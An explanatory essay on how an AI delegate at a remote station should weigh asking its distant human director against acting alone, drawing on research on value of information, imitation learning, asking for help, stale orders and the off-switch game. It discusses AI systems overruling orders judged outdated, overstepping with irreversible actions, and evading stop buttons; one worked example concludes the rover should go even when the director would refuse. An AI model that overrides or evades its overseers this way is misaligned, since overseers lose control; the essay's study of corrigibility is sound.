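The assistant estimates the value after the answer by averaging over the answers the person might give. If every likely answer would lead to the same choice, asking doesn't improve that decision, however uncertain the assistant is. In tests that covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A fixed confidence cut-off could do well, but the best cut-off changed with the penalty for asking a question. In one series of tests, it was 0.9 when the penalty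 was low and 0.5 when the penalty was ten times as large.

Calculations like this usually assume a prompt reply. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly limits its formula for the value of asking to cases where the answer returns immediately. With light-time delay, the calculation depends on whether the answer arrives before the deadline.

If the decision can wait, the drawbacks of asking include the value lost during the delay. Take a delegate that is 80% sure, with *G* = *L* = 10. Acting now is worth 6 points on average, and a correct answer from the director would raise that to 10, so asking gains 4 points before any losses are subtracted. If each minute of delay loses 0.05 points, that gain is gone after 80 minutes, including any time the director spends thinking. The delegate should therefore ask on Mars, where the signal's round trip takes less than 80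 minutes, but act without asking at Saturn, where it takes longer.

If the deadline falls before the answer can arrive, the answer can't help with that decision. But the delegate no longer has to choose between asking and acting. It can send the question at minute 0, act at minute 15, and receive the answer after minute 40, when it may still be useful for two other reasons.

The threshold is lower when the director can correct a wrong choice. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares asking first with acting and being corrected afterwards. When simulated users could easily correct its answers, the assistant asked fewer questions, because asking first often had no advantage. Suppose a wrong choice at the station loses 1 for the work of undoing it and 0.05 for each minute it stands.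 With *R* = 40 minutes, *L* is 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3 instead of 10. If waiting is still worth 8, as in the table for Mars, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 11/13, or about 0.85. This lower threshold applies to the schedule but not to a binding promise, which the director can't take back.

The other reason is that the answer may help with later decisions. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that carries a penalty of 0.15 and whose answer improves each relevant task by 0.05. Asking is not justified by any single task, but becomes worthwhile over four, which gain 0.20 in total. In the paper's simulations, 34.4% of the preferences worth learning over 20 tasks were not worth learning for any single task. A method that valued questions only by the current task learned 5.1% of these preferences, while one that also counted later tasks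 learned 80.3%. The director's view of this plume will arrive too late to act on, but it could improve the prediction for the next one. The delegate could also ask about lending the spare pump months before anyone needs it, when a 40-minute delay hardly matters.

A late answer can do harm if the work has already continued without it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing part at different points in the job. The table shows the share of tasks in one set that the agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

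| When the missing information arrived | What the goal was | Which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal halfway through was hardly better than never learning it. Finding out near the end which data to use was worse than never finding out, perhaps because it disrupted work that was nearly done. A delegate that starts a two-hour job at minute 0 and gets the director's considered answer at minute 55 is already almost halfway through, so it would do better to begin with steps that don't depend on the answer.

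The delegate also has to know what to ask. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had four leading models plan routes, staffing and similar work while a simulated operator held back facts missing from the records. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that made no difference. The operator could send up to 15 messages. With a 40-minute round trip, 15 separate exchanges would take ten hours, so a delegate would have to send its questions together, without knowing how the answer to one might change the next. Each irrelevant question would also take some of the director's attention.

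### Losses that are hard to put a number on

The rule needs a value for *L*, which is often unknown. We can average over a range of possible losses, but the worst cases then dominate the average. Suppose the loss is 10 in 99% of mismatches about the plume and 10,000 in the other 1%, because the rover is lost. The average loss is about 110, and the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.90. An engineer who put the chance of losing the rover at 0.1% would get an average loss of about 20 and a threshold of 0.60. The decision may then depend on an estimate that has hardly any evidence behind it.

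If the possible loss has no clear upper limit, the threshold approaches 1 and the rule always favours waiting, even when waiting might also be disastrous. *Proactive Service Agents* deals with severe losses separately. The designers set an unacceptable loss and a maximum probability of exceeding it, and the agent rules out any action above that probability, whatever the action might gain. It also rules out anything the user has not authorised. With the probability limit, the director does not have to assign a value to another crew's lives, but someone still has to estimate the probability.

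The delegate may have to estimate the stakes itself, since the director doesn't yet know that the decision exists. Suppose the delegate fails to notice that the other crew will build its repair plan around the pump, and sets *L* at 20 instead of 1,000. Its threshold drops from 0.988 to 0.60. A delegate that is 90% sure would then promise the pump, even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes language-model agents that took irreversible actions affecting users without recognising that they had gone beyond their competence. These agents also couldn't reliably tell who else their actions might affect.

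The director can reduce this risk by setting the stakes in advance for whole classes of decision, such as any promise to another crew, and having ordinary software apply them. In Liu and Du's assistant, for example, code that the model cannot override calculates prices and limits. But a new situation may not fit any class, and the delegate would then have to judge which is closest.

A mismatch may cause no loss that the station could measure, as when the rover returns undamaged with a valuable sample from a trip the director would have forbidden. With *L* = 0 and *W* = −2, the threshold is below zero, so the delegate should send the rover even when it is certain the director would refuse. A study of 30 people in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) found that trust fell sharply after an agent went further than the person wanted just once, although the task had turned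 out correctly. Better behaviour afterwards did not always restore that trust. The director could include lost trust in *L*, but may also object to being overruled on a matter that was theirs to decide, whatever the loss.

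## How mistakes build up while help is out of reach

The director's objection to a decision reaches the delegate at least one round trip after the decision is made, and the delegate may make many more decisions before then. Sending the rover to the plume involves a series of choices, such as which way to go round a rock and how much charge to keep for the drive home. Suppose the delegate makes one such choice a minute during a 40-minute round trip, and each has an independent 98% chance of matching what the director would have chosen. The chance that all 40 match is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, and the expected number of mismatches is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8.

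| Round trip | Roughly where | Chance of no mismatch at 98% | Match rate needed for a 90% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Mars at its closest | 89% | 98.3% |
| 40 minutes | Mars when far away | 45% | 99.74% |
| 80 minutes | Jupiter | 20% | 99.87% |
| 180 minutes | Saturn | 2.6% | 99.94% |
| 500 minutes | Neptune | 0.004% | 99.98% |

One decision a minute is a high rate. A delegate that made ten decisions a day would usually make none during a 40-minute signal round trip, so on Mars mistakes would build up mostly during continuous work, such as driving, and during solar conjunction, when the average gap in contact is 11.75 days. At ten decisions a day, the chance of no mismatch over that gap is about 9%.

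Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A delegate that misunderstands the purpose of one trip in 50, and gets every choice on that trip wrong, also matches the director 98% of the time. It has a 98% chance of a round trip without mismatches and a 2% chance of 40 in a row. The average is still 0.8 mismatches per round trip, but it can rise too, because a mistake may change the situations the delegate faces next.

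### One mistake leads to unfamiliar situations

*Behaviour cloning* means training a model to predict what someone did in recorded situations. It is the simplest form of *imitation learning*, in which machines learn by copying. (Papers in this field call the person being copied the expert, the demonstrator or the mentor, and here that person is the principal.) Suppose the delegate has learned only from records of the director's drives on firm ground. If it takes a wrong turn into soft sand, it has no examples of what the director would do there. Its error rate in the sand may be far above 2%, and the next mistake may take the rover in deeper.

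Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how much mistakes can build up when a learner imitates an expert. Let *T* be the number of decisions and ε the learner's average error rate in situations the expert encounters. If each decision carries a loss between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. With *T* = 40 and ε = 0.02, that is 32, compared with 0.8 if mistakes didn't affect later situations.

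The result depends on what happens after a mistake. All four delegates in the table below have an average error rate of 2% while they stay on the director's path.

| After a mistake | Expected mismatches in 40 decisions | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| The next decision is as easy as before | 0.8 | 45% |
| Every decision is wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | 10.3 | 45% |
| Every later decision is wrong | 12.8 | 45% |
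| Every later decision is wrong, and the whole error rate falls on the first decision | 32 | 20% |

The formula in the second row comes from earlier work on predicting sequences and is quoted in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). For example, suppose a delegate must alternate between two air tanks every minute, and chooses each time by checking which one it used last. If it slips once, it will be out of step until another slip corrects it, even if it follows the rule perfectly in between.

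In the last row, the 2% average error rate over 40 decisions comes from an 80% chance of failing the first decision and no chance of failing any other. If the first failure ruins the rest, the expected number of mismatches is 0.8 × 40 = 32. This case is extreme, but it shows that the bound can't be lowered without further assumptions. It also shows why a station should check where in a drive a delegate's errors fall, since a 2% error rate is much more worrying if the errors come at the start.

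At a 2% error rate, the bound is uninformative for runs of more than 50 decisions. Beyond that point *T*²ε is larger than *T*, the number of decisions, and a delegate can't make more mistakes than decisions.

### Correcting the delegate where it goes wrong

The remedy is to train the delegate on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

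1. Record the expert at work and train a first model on the records.
2. Let the model act, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Have the expert say what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the records, train a new model on all of them, and repeat.

For a learner with error rate ε in the situations its own decisions lead to, the excess cost is at most *uT*ε. Here *u* is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a wrong turn adds one unit and the expert could then carry on as usual, *u* is 1 and the limit is 0.8. If getting back to the planned route would add five units, the limit is 4. If the rover is stuck for good, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is 32 again. The limit therefore falls from 32 to 0.8 only if the director could recover from the mistakes with little added cost.

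It also requires the same 2% error rate in harder situations. DAgger's guarantee uses the error rate of the best available model on all the situations collected, plus a constant, and holds after a number of training rounds roughly proportional to *uT*. If no available model does well in soft sand, more corrections won't bring the error rate down to 2%.

Light-time delay does not prevent this training, because the expert in step 3 can answer days later. A director on Earth could review recordings of the delegate's practice drives. However, the delegate has to make mistakes during training, and the method assumes that each practice run can start afresh. A station with only one rover cannot risk getting it stuck for practice, but the delegate could train in a simulator if it is accurate enough.

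Nobody corrects the delegate during a real round trip, so the lower figure applies only if training has already covered the kinds of trouble the delegate gets into.

### What later theory has revised

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that longer tasks don't always require far more data for plain copying, although that had long been the usual reading of these results. They studied how many recorded runs a learner needs to do well over a whole task. Their work did not change the limit for a learner with a given error rate.

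Their analysis concerns training with *logarithmic loss*, which is also how language models learn to predict text. The penalty is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the expert actually did. A model that gave it 50% receives a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% receives 4.6. Under the older analysis, the number of recorded runs needed grew with *T*². With logarithmic loss it grows only in proportion to *T*, on three conditions:

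- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
- One of the candidate models matches the expert exactly.
- The learner uses the same model at every step instead of learning a separate rule for each.

This is because the learner and such an expert follow the same path until the learner first departs from it. The chance that the learner departs at some point is therefore the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the learner's own, so records of the expert are enough to estimate it. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, learners did no worse on longer tasks, relative to the total reward available.

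Directors don't always do the same thing in the same situation, just as people's survey answers vary from one occasion to the next. Foster and colleagues prove that when an expert's choices vary, the number of runs needed can still grow with *T*², though more slowly if departures from the expert's choices are easy to recover from.

The second condition is also doubtful. A director may decide on a route after a phone call with the drilling team, and the call may never appear in the station's log. No model given only the log can then match the director exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and found that errors again build up with the length of the task. They measure error as the squared distance between the learner's whole runs and the expert's. With any training method that sums a separate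 penalty for each step, the learner's error can exceed that of the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to *T*.

Other methods could in principle avoid this growth in errors, but the known one takes too much computation to be practical. For one simple family of models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can do much better. A delegate trained like a language model could therefore drift from the director's decisions on a long drive, no matter how many logs it was trained on. Adding the director's reasons to the logs might help more than adding more decisions.

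### Asking instead of guessing

A delegate could also ask the director when it is unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that does this and never needs to start afresh. It works as follows:

1. The learner starts with many candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight.
2. Whenever it sees a choice by the demonstrator, it raises the weight of the models that predicted it.
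3. It sets aside models whose weight is very small compared with that of the leading ones. A number α sets the cut-off, and a smaller α keeps more models.
4. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining model gives.
5. It acts with those probabilities and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Say three models of the director remain when the plume appears.

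| | Send the rover | Film from the station | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Model C | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Lowest | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.75, so the learner asks with probability 0.25. It would never ask if the models agreed completely, and it would always ask if each were certain of a different action, because the lowest probabilities would then all be zero.

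Taking the minimum ensures that the learner never chooses an action by itself more often than the director would, as long as the true model of the director is among those remaining. The learner asks with probability θ, and the director then chooses, so each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely overall as it would be if the director made every decision. These factors multiply over a series of decisions. If θ never exceeds 1% in 40 decisions, the product is at most 1.01⁴⁰, or about 1.5. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance under the director would then have at most a 1.5 in 1,000 chance under the learner.

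The main theorem extends this to learners that begin with no data. If an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the theorem limits how likely it can be with the learner acting, and that limit approaches zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. No one has to list the bad events in advance or say how bad they are. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the probability that the learner will ask for help falls towards zero over time, and that the true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is the true model's starting weight.

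However, the general limit is extremely loose. With two possible actions, α = 0.01 and *w* = 0.5, it is useful over 40 decisions only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰. The simpler calculation with 1 + θ is more useful for a short run, but it applies only if the learner already has little reason to ask.

A small simulation suggests that the method can work better than its worst case. In it, a travel agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't suit them. The learner considered about half a million models of the agent. About 12,300 of the 32,768 time steps called for a recommendation. The learner asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The simulation was built to meet the theory's main assumption, because the candidate models included the true agent.

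The theorem also assumes that neither the demonstrator nor the surroundings react to *who* made a choice. This assumption may not hold at the station. A neighbouring crew might rely less on a promise from the delegate than on the same promise from the director, and the director might judge a decision differently after learning that the delegate has already made it.

### Learning without a catastrophe

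*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses similarity between situations instead of the weighted models. It defines a catastrophe as any harm that cannot be repaired, so losing the station's only rover would count. The learner's score is its chance of making all its decisions without a catastrophe, and the goal is to come close to the mentor's score.

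Their first result is that, in general, a learner that asks its mentor for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many narrow groups, each with its own safe action, so an answer about one group doesn't help with the others. If the director's judgement had a different exception for every narrow type of request, past answers would likewise be useless for new types.

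The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's way of choosing must be simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. Advice for one situation must also be nearly as safe in a similar one, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell call *local generalization*. Formally, using the advice for situation *x*′ in situation *x*, instead of the advice for *x*, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

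The learner picks a likely action and looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. The random questions limit how many mistakes it makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. With both, the added chance of catastrophe and the rate of asking approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

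Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to learners that must also do useful work when some actions are irreversible. Much of the earlier theory compares a learner with an ideal one in the situations the learner has reached, so a learner that wrecks the rover on the first day can score perfectly, because nobody could drive it afterwards. The 2025 paper instead compares two runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the learner, so wrecking the rover counts against the learner every day that the mentor would still have been driving. Even on this measure, the learner's average shortfall and its rate of asking for help both approach zero.

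If ten numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on the share of decisions that need a question falls by only about 27% when the learner makes 1,000 times as many decisions. The learner also needs an accurate measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. Without an accurate measure, the delegate might not distinguish the request for the only spare pump from any other request for equipment.

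### The answer has to come before the action

All three results assume that the mentor answers before the learner acts. This assumption is explicit in the 2025 paper, where at each step the learner sees the situation, decides whether to ask, sees the answer, and only then acts. With a 40-minute round trip and one decision a minute, the answer to the first question arrives about 40 decisions too late.

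How much this matters depends on how often the delegate would have asked. Suppose that, without an answer, Cohen and colleagues' learner divides the leftover probability θ among the actions in proportion to their minimums. In the plume example, the chance of sending the rover rises from 0.60 to 0.80, which is too high if Model B is true. In general, an action can be up to 1/(1 − θ) times as likely as under the director, compared with up to 1 + θ times when the learner can ask.

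When θ is 1%, both factors are about 1.01, so losing the answer hardly matters for that decision. When θ is 90%, the factor is 1.9 with an answer and 10 without one. When the models disagree completely, every minimum is zero, so the learner has no basis for dividing up the leftover probability. The delay therefore removes the protection in the unforeseen situations that a delegate is supposed to handle.

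The method of Plaut and colleagues fails at the same point. The delegate can still follow its best prediction in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it would have to act on that prediction without the help that was meant to limit the harm.

### What a holding action restores

A holding action can put the answer back in front of the decision. Suppose the delegate is unsure about a slope and parks the rover on level ground. It asks the director, waits 55 minutes for a considered answer, and then follows it. If nothing important has changed, the director has made the decision much as if they had been there. The guarantees then carry over with time counted in decisions instead of minutes. None of these papers proves that for a delayed mentor, but it follows from their assumptions if the holding action meets four conditions:

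- It lasts at least *R* + *w*, the round trip plus the time the director needs to think.
- It does no irreversible harm in that time.
- It leaves the same options open, so that the answer still fits the situation when it arrives.
- Other decisions the delegate makes in the meantime don't disturb it.

Reserving the pump only partly meets the second condition, because the other crew still has to commit to a repair plan before the answer arrives. A 30-minute hold fails the first condition and helps only if the delegate can renew it.

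Even a perfect hold changes what the guarantee means. A director at the station would never park the rover for 55 minutes to wait for their own answer, so the original theorem does not limit the risk that the battery runs down during that time. The fair comparison is with a director on Earth who uses the same holding actions. The delegate can then be about as safe as remote control by the director, which is less safe than having the director on site.

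Holding can also slow the work. Suppose the delegate makes one decision a minute, is unsure about one in 20, and each hold lasts 55 minutes. If every hold stops all other work, 20 decisions take 75 minutes instead of 20, so the station runs at about a quarter of its normal speed. If no hold delays other work, the station runs at full speed but has an average of 2.75 decisions on hold.

Sometimes no answer will come at all, as in the middle of a conjunction. Liaw and Plaut (2025) note in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a system may have to behave safely on its own for a while even when help will eventually arrive. They study a learner that has no mentor but can always decline to act, which gains and loses nothing. Acting can bring only a limited gain but an unlimited loss. The learner starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations, and the value of acting falls at a limited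 rate as situations become less familiar.

Suppose holding is worth 0, and acting is worth 1 in the most familiar situation, with its value falling by at most 2 for each unit of distance from that situation. At a distance of 0.5, acting can't be worse than holding, but at a distance of 3 it might lose 5. The learner therefore tries acting only within a trusted region around what it knows, and stops wherever experience has shown that acting does harm. If situations keep coming from a fixed distribution, the learner's average shortfall approaches zero.

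Liaw and Plaut also prove that a learner can do badly with either too little caution or too much. A learner that acts first and learns later can have an infinite expected loss from its first action. But if every situation is far from familiar, no learner is guaranteed to close the gap. Its only safe course is to hold every time, and it may miss opportunities for ever because it never learns what acting would have done.

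Outside conjunction, a delegate that holds and asks the director can learn from the answer what to do next time. A station could therefore let its delegate be very cautious in the first months, when each hold brings a useful answer, and expect fewer holds later.

### When nothing can be held

Plaut and colleagues (2025) illustrate the hardest case with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and nothing it has seen indicates which is which. Without further assumptions, no learner can do better than guess. A mentor can solve the problem by identifying the right action, but only if the answer arrives before the learner has to act.

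A delegate has a model of the director, so it can still act on its best prediction as long as the chance of a match is above the threshold for that decision. But while help is out of reach, it has no guarantee that the risk of a mismatch will shrink with experience or stay small over many decisions. If a delegate faces five irreversible decisions, each with an independent 10% chance of a mismatch, the chance of at least one mismatch is 41%.

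One way to reduce how often this happens is for the delegate to ask earlier, when the next hour might lead somewhere unfamiliar, instead of waiting until it does. A rover approaching rough ground could send its question while it still has 55 minutes of ordinary driving ahead. This works only for trouble the delegate can foresee, so it wouldn't help with a plume that rises without warning.

The delegate can also prefer actions that the director could recover from. This lowers *u*, and with it the *uT*ε limit, even if the delegate's predictions don't improve. Driving to the near edge of the plume and turning back may match the director's wishes less closely than driving to the vent, but the rover would be easier to bring home if the prediction were wrong.

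### Late answers still train the delegate

An answer that arrives too late to guide a decision is still evidence about the director. Cohen and colleagues' learner could use it to reweight its models, since what the director would have done at minute 15 is just as informative at minute 55. DAgger also collects this kind of data, because late answers concern situations the delegate has reached. As with any training on the director's answers, the director must answer without knowing what the delegate did.

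Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much a delay slows learning. They measure *regret*, the total by which a learner falls short of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Their method runs several copies of an ordinary learner. After one copy makes a prediction, it waits for feedback while another copy makes the next decision. With one decision a minute and feedback 40 minutes later, 41 copies take turns, and each learns as if there were no delay.

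Each copy sees only one decision in 41, so it learns more slowly. If a single learner's regret after *n* decisions is at most √*n*, the combined regret of the 41 copies is at most 41 × √(*n*/41), which is √41, or about 6.4, times the single learner's limit. After 10,000 decisions, the limit is about 640 instead of 100. With a 500-minute round trip, the limit would be about 22 times the single learner's.

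That limit applies when situations can change in any way, even as if an opponent had chosen them. If they are instead drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the delay only *adds* to the regret, in proportion to the largest number of answers outstanding at once. With 40 outstanding and a proportionality constant of 1, the limit after 10,000 decisions would be about 140. The extra regret comes mostly at the start, when the delegate may repeat the same mistake 40 times before the first correction arrives. A station's decisions probably fall between the two cases, since equipment faults recur in similar forms but other crews change their plans in response to what the delegate does.

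Later research has covered many more kinds of problem. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites extensions to settings where each action affects later situations, and methods that cope with a few extremely long delays.

The regret that Joulani and colleagues measure is the wrong measure for irreversible acts. It compares the learner with the fixed rule on the same series of situations, so it leaves out any harm the learner does by changing which situations follow. It also allows early losses as long as the average improves. The measure does suit the schedule, which the director can reopen, and most of the small choices on a rover's drive.

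In the pump example, the director's refusal reaches the station at minute 55, and the delegate becomes less likely to promise the only spare again. By then, the other crew may have taken its own pump apart because it was counting on the spare. The station can limit such losses by making the delegate wait for the director's answer on one irreversible commitment before it makes another of the same type. The delegate could still make the first mistake, but it could not repeat it 40 times while the correction was on its way.

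## When the person's real instruction arrives late

A late answer from the director can be an order as well as evidence. Suppose the other crew asks for the spare pump at minute 0, and the delegate acts on the request at minute 10. The request reaches Earth at minute 20, the director replies at once, and the order arrives at minute 40. The order comes from the real principal, but it is based on the station as it was at minute 0. The delegate also predicts what the director would say about the station as it is now, and that prediction may conflict with the order.

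| Case | What the delegate did at minute 10 | What happened next | Order that arrives at minute 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess | Reserved the pump, expecting the director to refuse | Nothing | "Promise it to them" |
| Failing pump | Reserved the pump | At minute 30, the station's own pump began to fail | "Promise it to them" |
| Dismantled pump | Promised the pump | At minute 25, the other crew took its own pump apart, relying on the promise | "Keep the pump" |

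After the wrong guess, the order still fits the situation and the delegate should obey it. In the other two cases it is a *stale instruction*, a real order based on a situation that has since changed. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), which is about AI agents that operate computer screens, similarly defines a stale action as one that was valid when the agent chose it but became invalid because of a screen change the agent didn't cause. The case of the dismantled pump would not meet that definition, because the delegate's own promise led to the change. If a delegate could ignore any order that its own actions had made outdated, it could avoid orders by acting before they arrived.

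The director learns at minute 30 what the delegate did at minute 10, so no response can arrive before minute 50. The director therefore sent the order that arrives at minute 40 without knowing what the delegate had done, which makes it a good test of the delegate's prediction. The delegate can also work out when a better-informed order might come. News of the failing pump leaves at minute 30, so a reply could arrive at minute 70. Ordinary software can calculate these times without a model of the director.

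Current agents often act on outdated instructions. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) compared coding agents whose instruction file contained one outdated line with agents that had the corrected line. Agents followed an outdated command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in 55 of 80. In 84 runs with an outdated file location, they never used it, because they quickly found the right file on their own. Agents with the corrected line made none of these errors.

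### Evidence or command

The order about the failing pump shows that the director would give up the only spare to help another crew while the station's own pump was working. It gives little evidence of what the director would want once that pump was failing. The delegate could use the order to correct its model of the director, then apply that model to the present facts. This respects what the director was trying to achieve, and a sensible human deputy might do the same.

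The argument "you would agree if you knew" is dangerous because a delegate could use it against any order. With a 40-minute round trip, every order is based on information at least 40 minutes old when it arrives, and a station with thousands of sensors will always have recorded something the director hadn't seen. The director also can't contradict the delegate until another round trip has passed.

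Even an honest delegate would often misuse the exception if stale orders were rare. Suppose 5 late orders in 100 are stale, and the delegate correctly tells stale orders from sound ones 90% of the time. On average it would refuse 4.5 stale orders and 9.5 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. Refusing could be worthwhile only if obeying a stale order did more than about twice as much harm as refusing a sound one.

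### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a simpler version of this conflict, in which a person can stop a robot before it acts. The robot has three options. It can act at once, which is worth some unknown amount *U* to the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, which is worth *U* if the person allows it and 0 if the person stops it.

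*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that the user will approve, and the bookings they approve are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

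Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person's decision is never worse for a robot than the alternatives if the person always makes the choice that is best for them. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. The robot accepts being stopped because it is uncertain what the person wants, so its incentive to wait weakens as it becomes more certain. The incentive can also disappear if the person chooses badly. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the child switch it off.

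The game assumes that the answer concerns the situation in which the robot will act. Neth drops the assumption that answers are reliable, to allow for garbled speech, lies and self-deception. Suppose the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, with all values equally likely, so the assistant is 90% sure the user will want it. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

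A stale order has the same effect as a misleading answer, even when the director's judgement is perfect. If 5% of late orders called for the wrong action, the confident assistant would have no reason to defer. By the same calculation, the less certain assistant in Russell's example would defer until about 31% were wrong. So the more certain a delegate is of what the director wants, the smaller the share of stale orders needed to remove its reason to obey.

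Neth also distinguishes deferring to a person's answer from listening to it. An assistant that hears the answer and makes its own choice never expects to do worse than one that must follow the answer. This supports treating a late order as evidence, but the expectation is only as reliable as the assistant's beliefs about the person. The off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without requiring those beliefs to be accurate.

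### When the model of the person is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and may decline it. The robot can use all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then do whatever is best on that estimate. If its model of the person is correct and its estimate is the best possible, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. If the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve their own wishes, it does better, but only because it sometimes disobeys.

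In this model the person knows the current situation, so they give bad orders only when their judgement is bad. With light-time delay, a person with good judgement can also give a bad order because their information is out of date. This strengthens the case for disobeying, but only while the robot's model of the person is right.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots with wrong models of a person who cared about ten features of each action. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. For example, the director may care about both the drilling and good relations with other crews, while the delegate's model includes only the drilling. However much weight the model gave the drilling, lending the pump would never be the best choice, so the delegate would treat the order to lend it as a slip and refuse. Robots whose models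 included irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its own method, given each order alone, would have led it to obey. If the model is complete, the method should nearly always have done so. Otherwise, the robot keeps obeying instead of trusting its estimate. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. A station would have to exclude stale orders from the test, because a change on Mars could otherwise look like a gap in the model of the director. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

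Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a stop button may not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. In his example, the robot's account of what the person values has a 10% chance of containing an error. In half of those cases, the robot does something that loses 50, whatever the person orders. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which makes it negative. Adding a stop order changes nothing, because the error leaves the robot with no reason to follow it. If programmers hard-code obedience to the stop order, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can avoid situations in which the order would work.

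### Who knows more

The delegate knows more about the station, while the director knows more about their own wishes and news from Earth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues study this kind of split in knowledge in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

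| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has, so the user does best by refusing on the old system and approving on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. Waiting every time is therefore not the best policy, even with a perfectly rational user. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the AI defer less, so sending the director more data would not necessarily make a delegate more obedient.

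*Fully updated deference* raises a more general objection. An AI that defers to people only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can from watching them, even if its method of learning has led it to the wrong conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply by MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's research group. The argument applies to a delegate with years of the director's logs. The delegate may be nearly certain what the director wants and still not know something that nobody wrote down.

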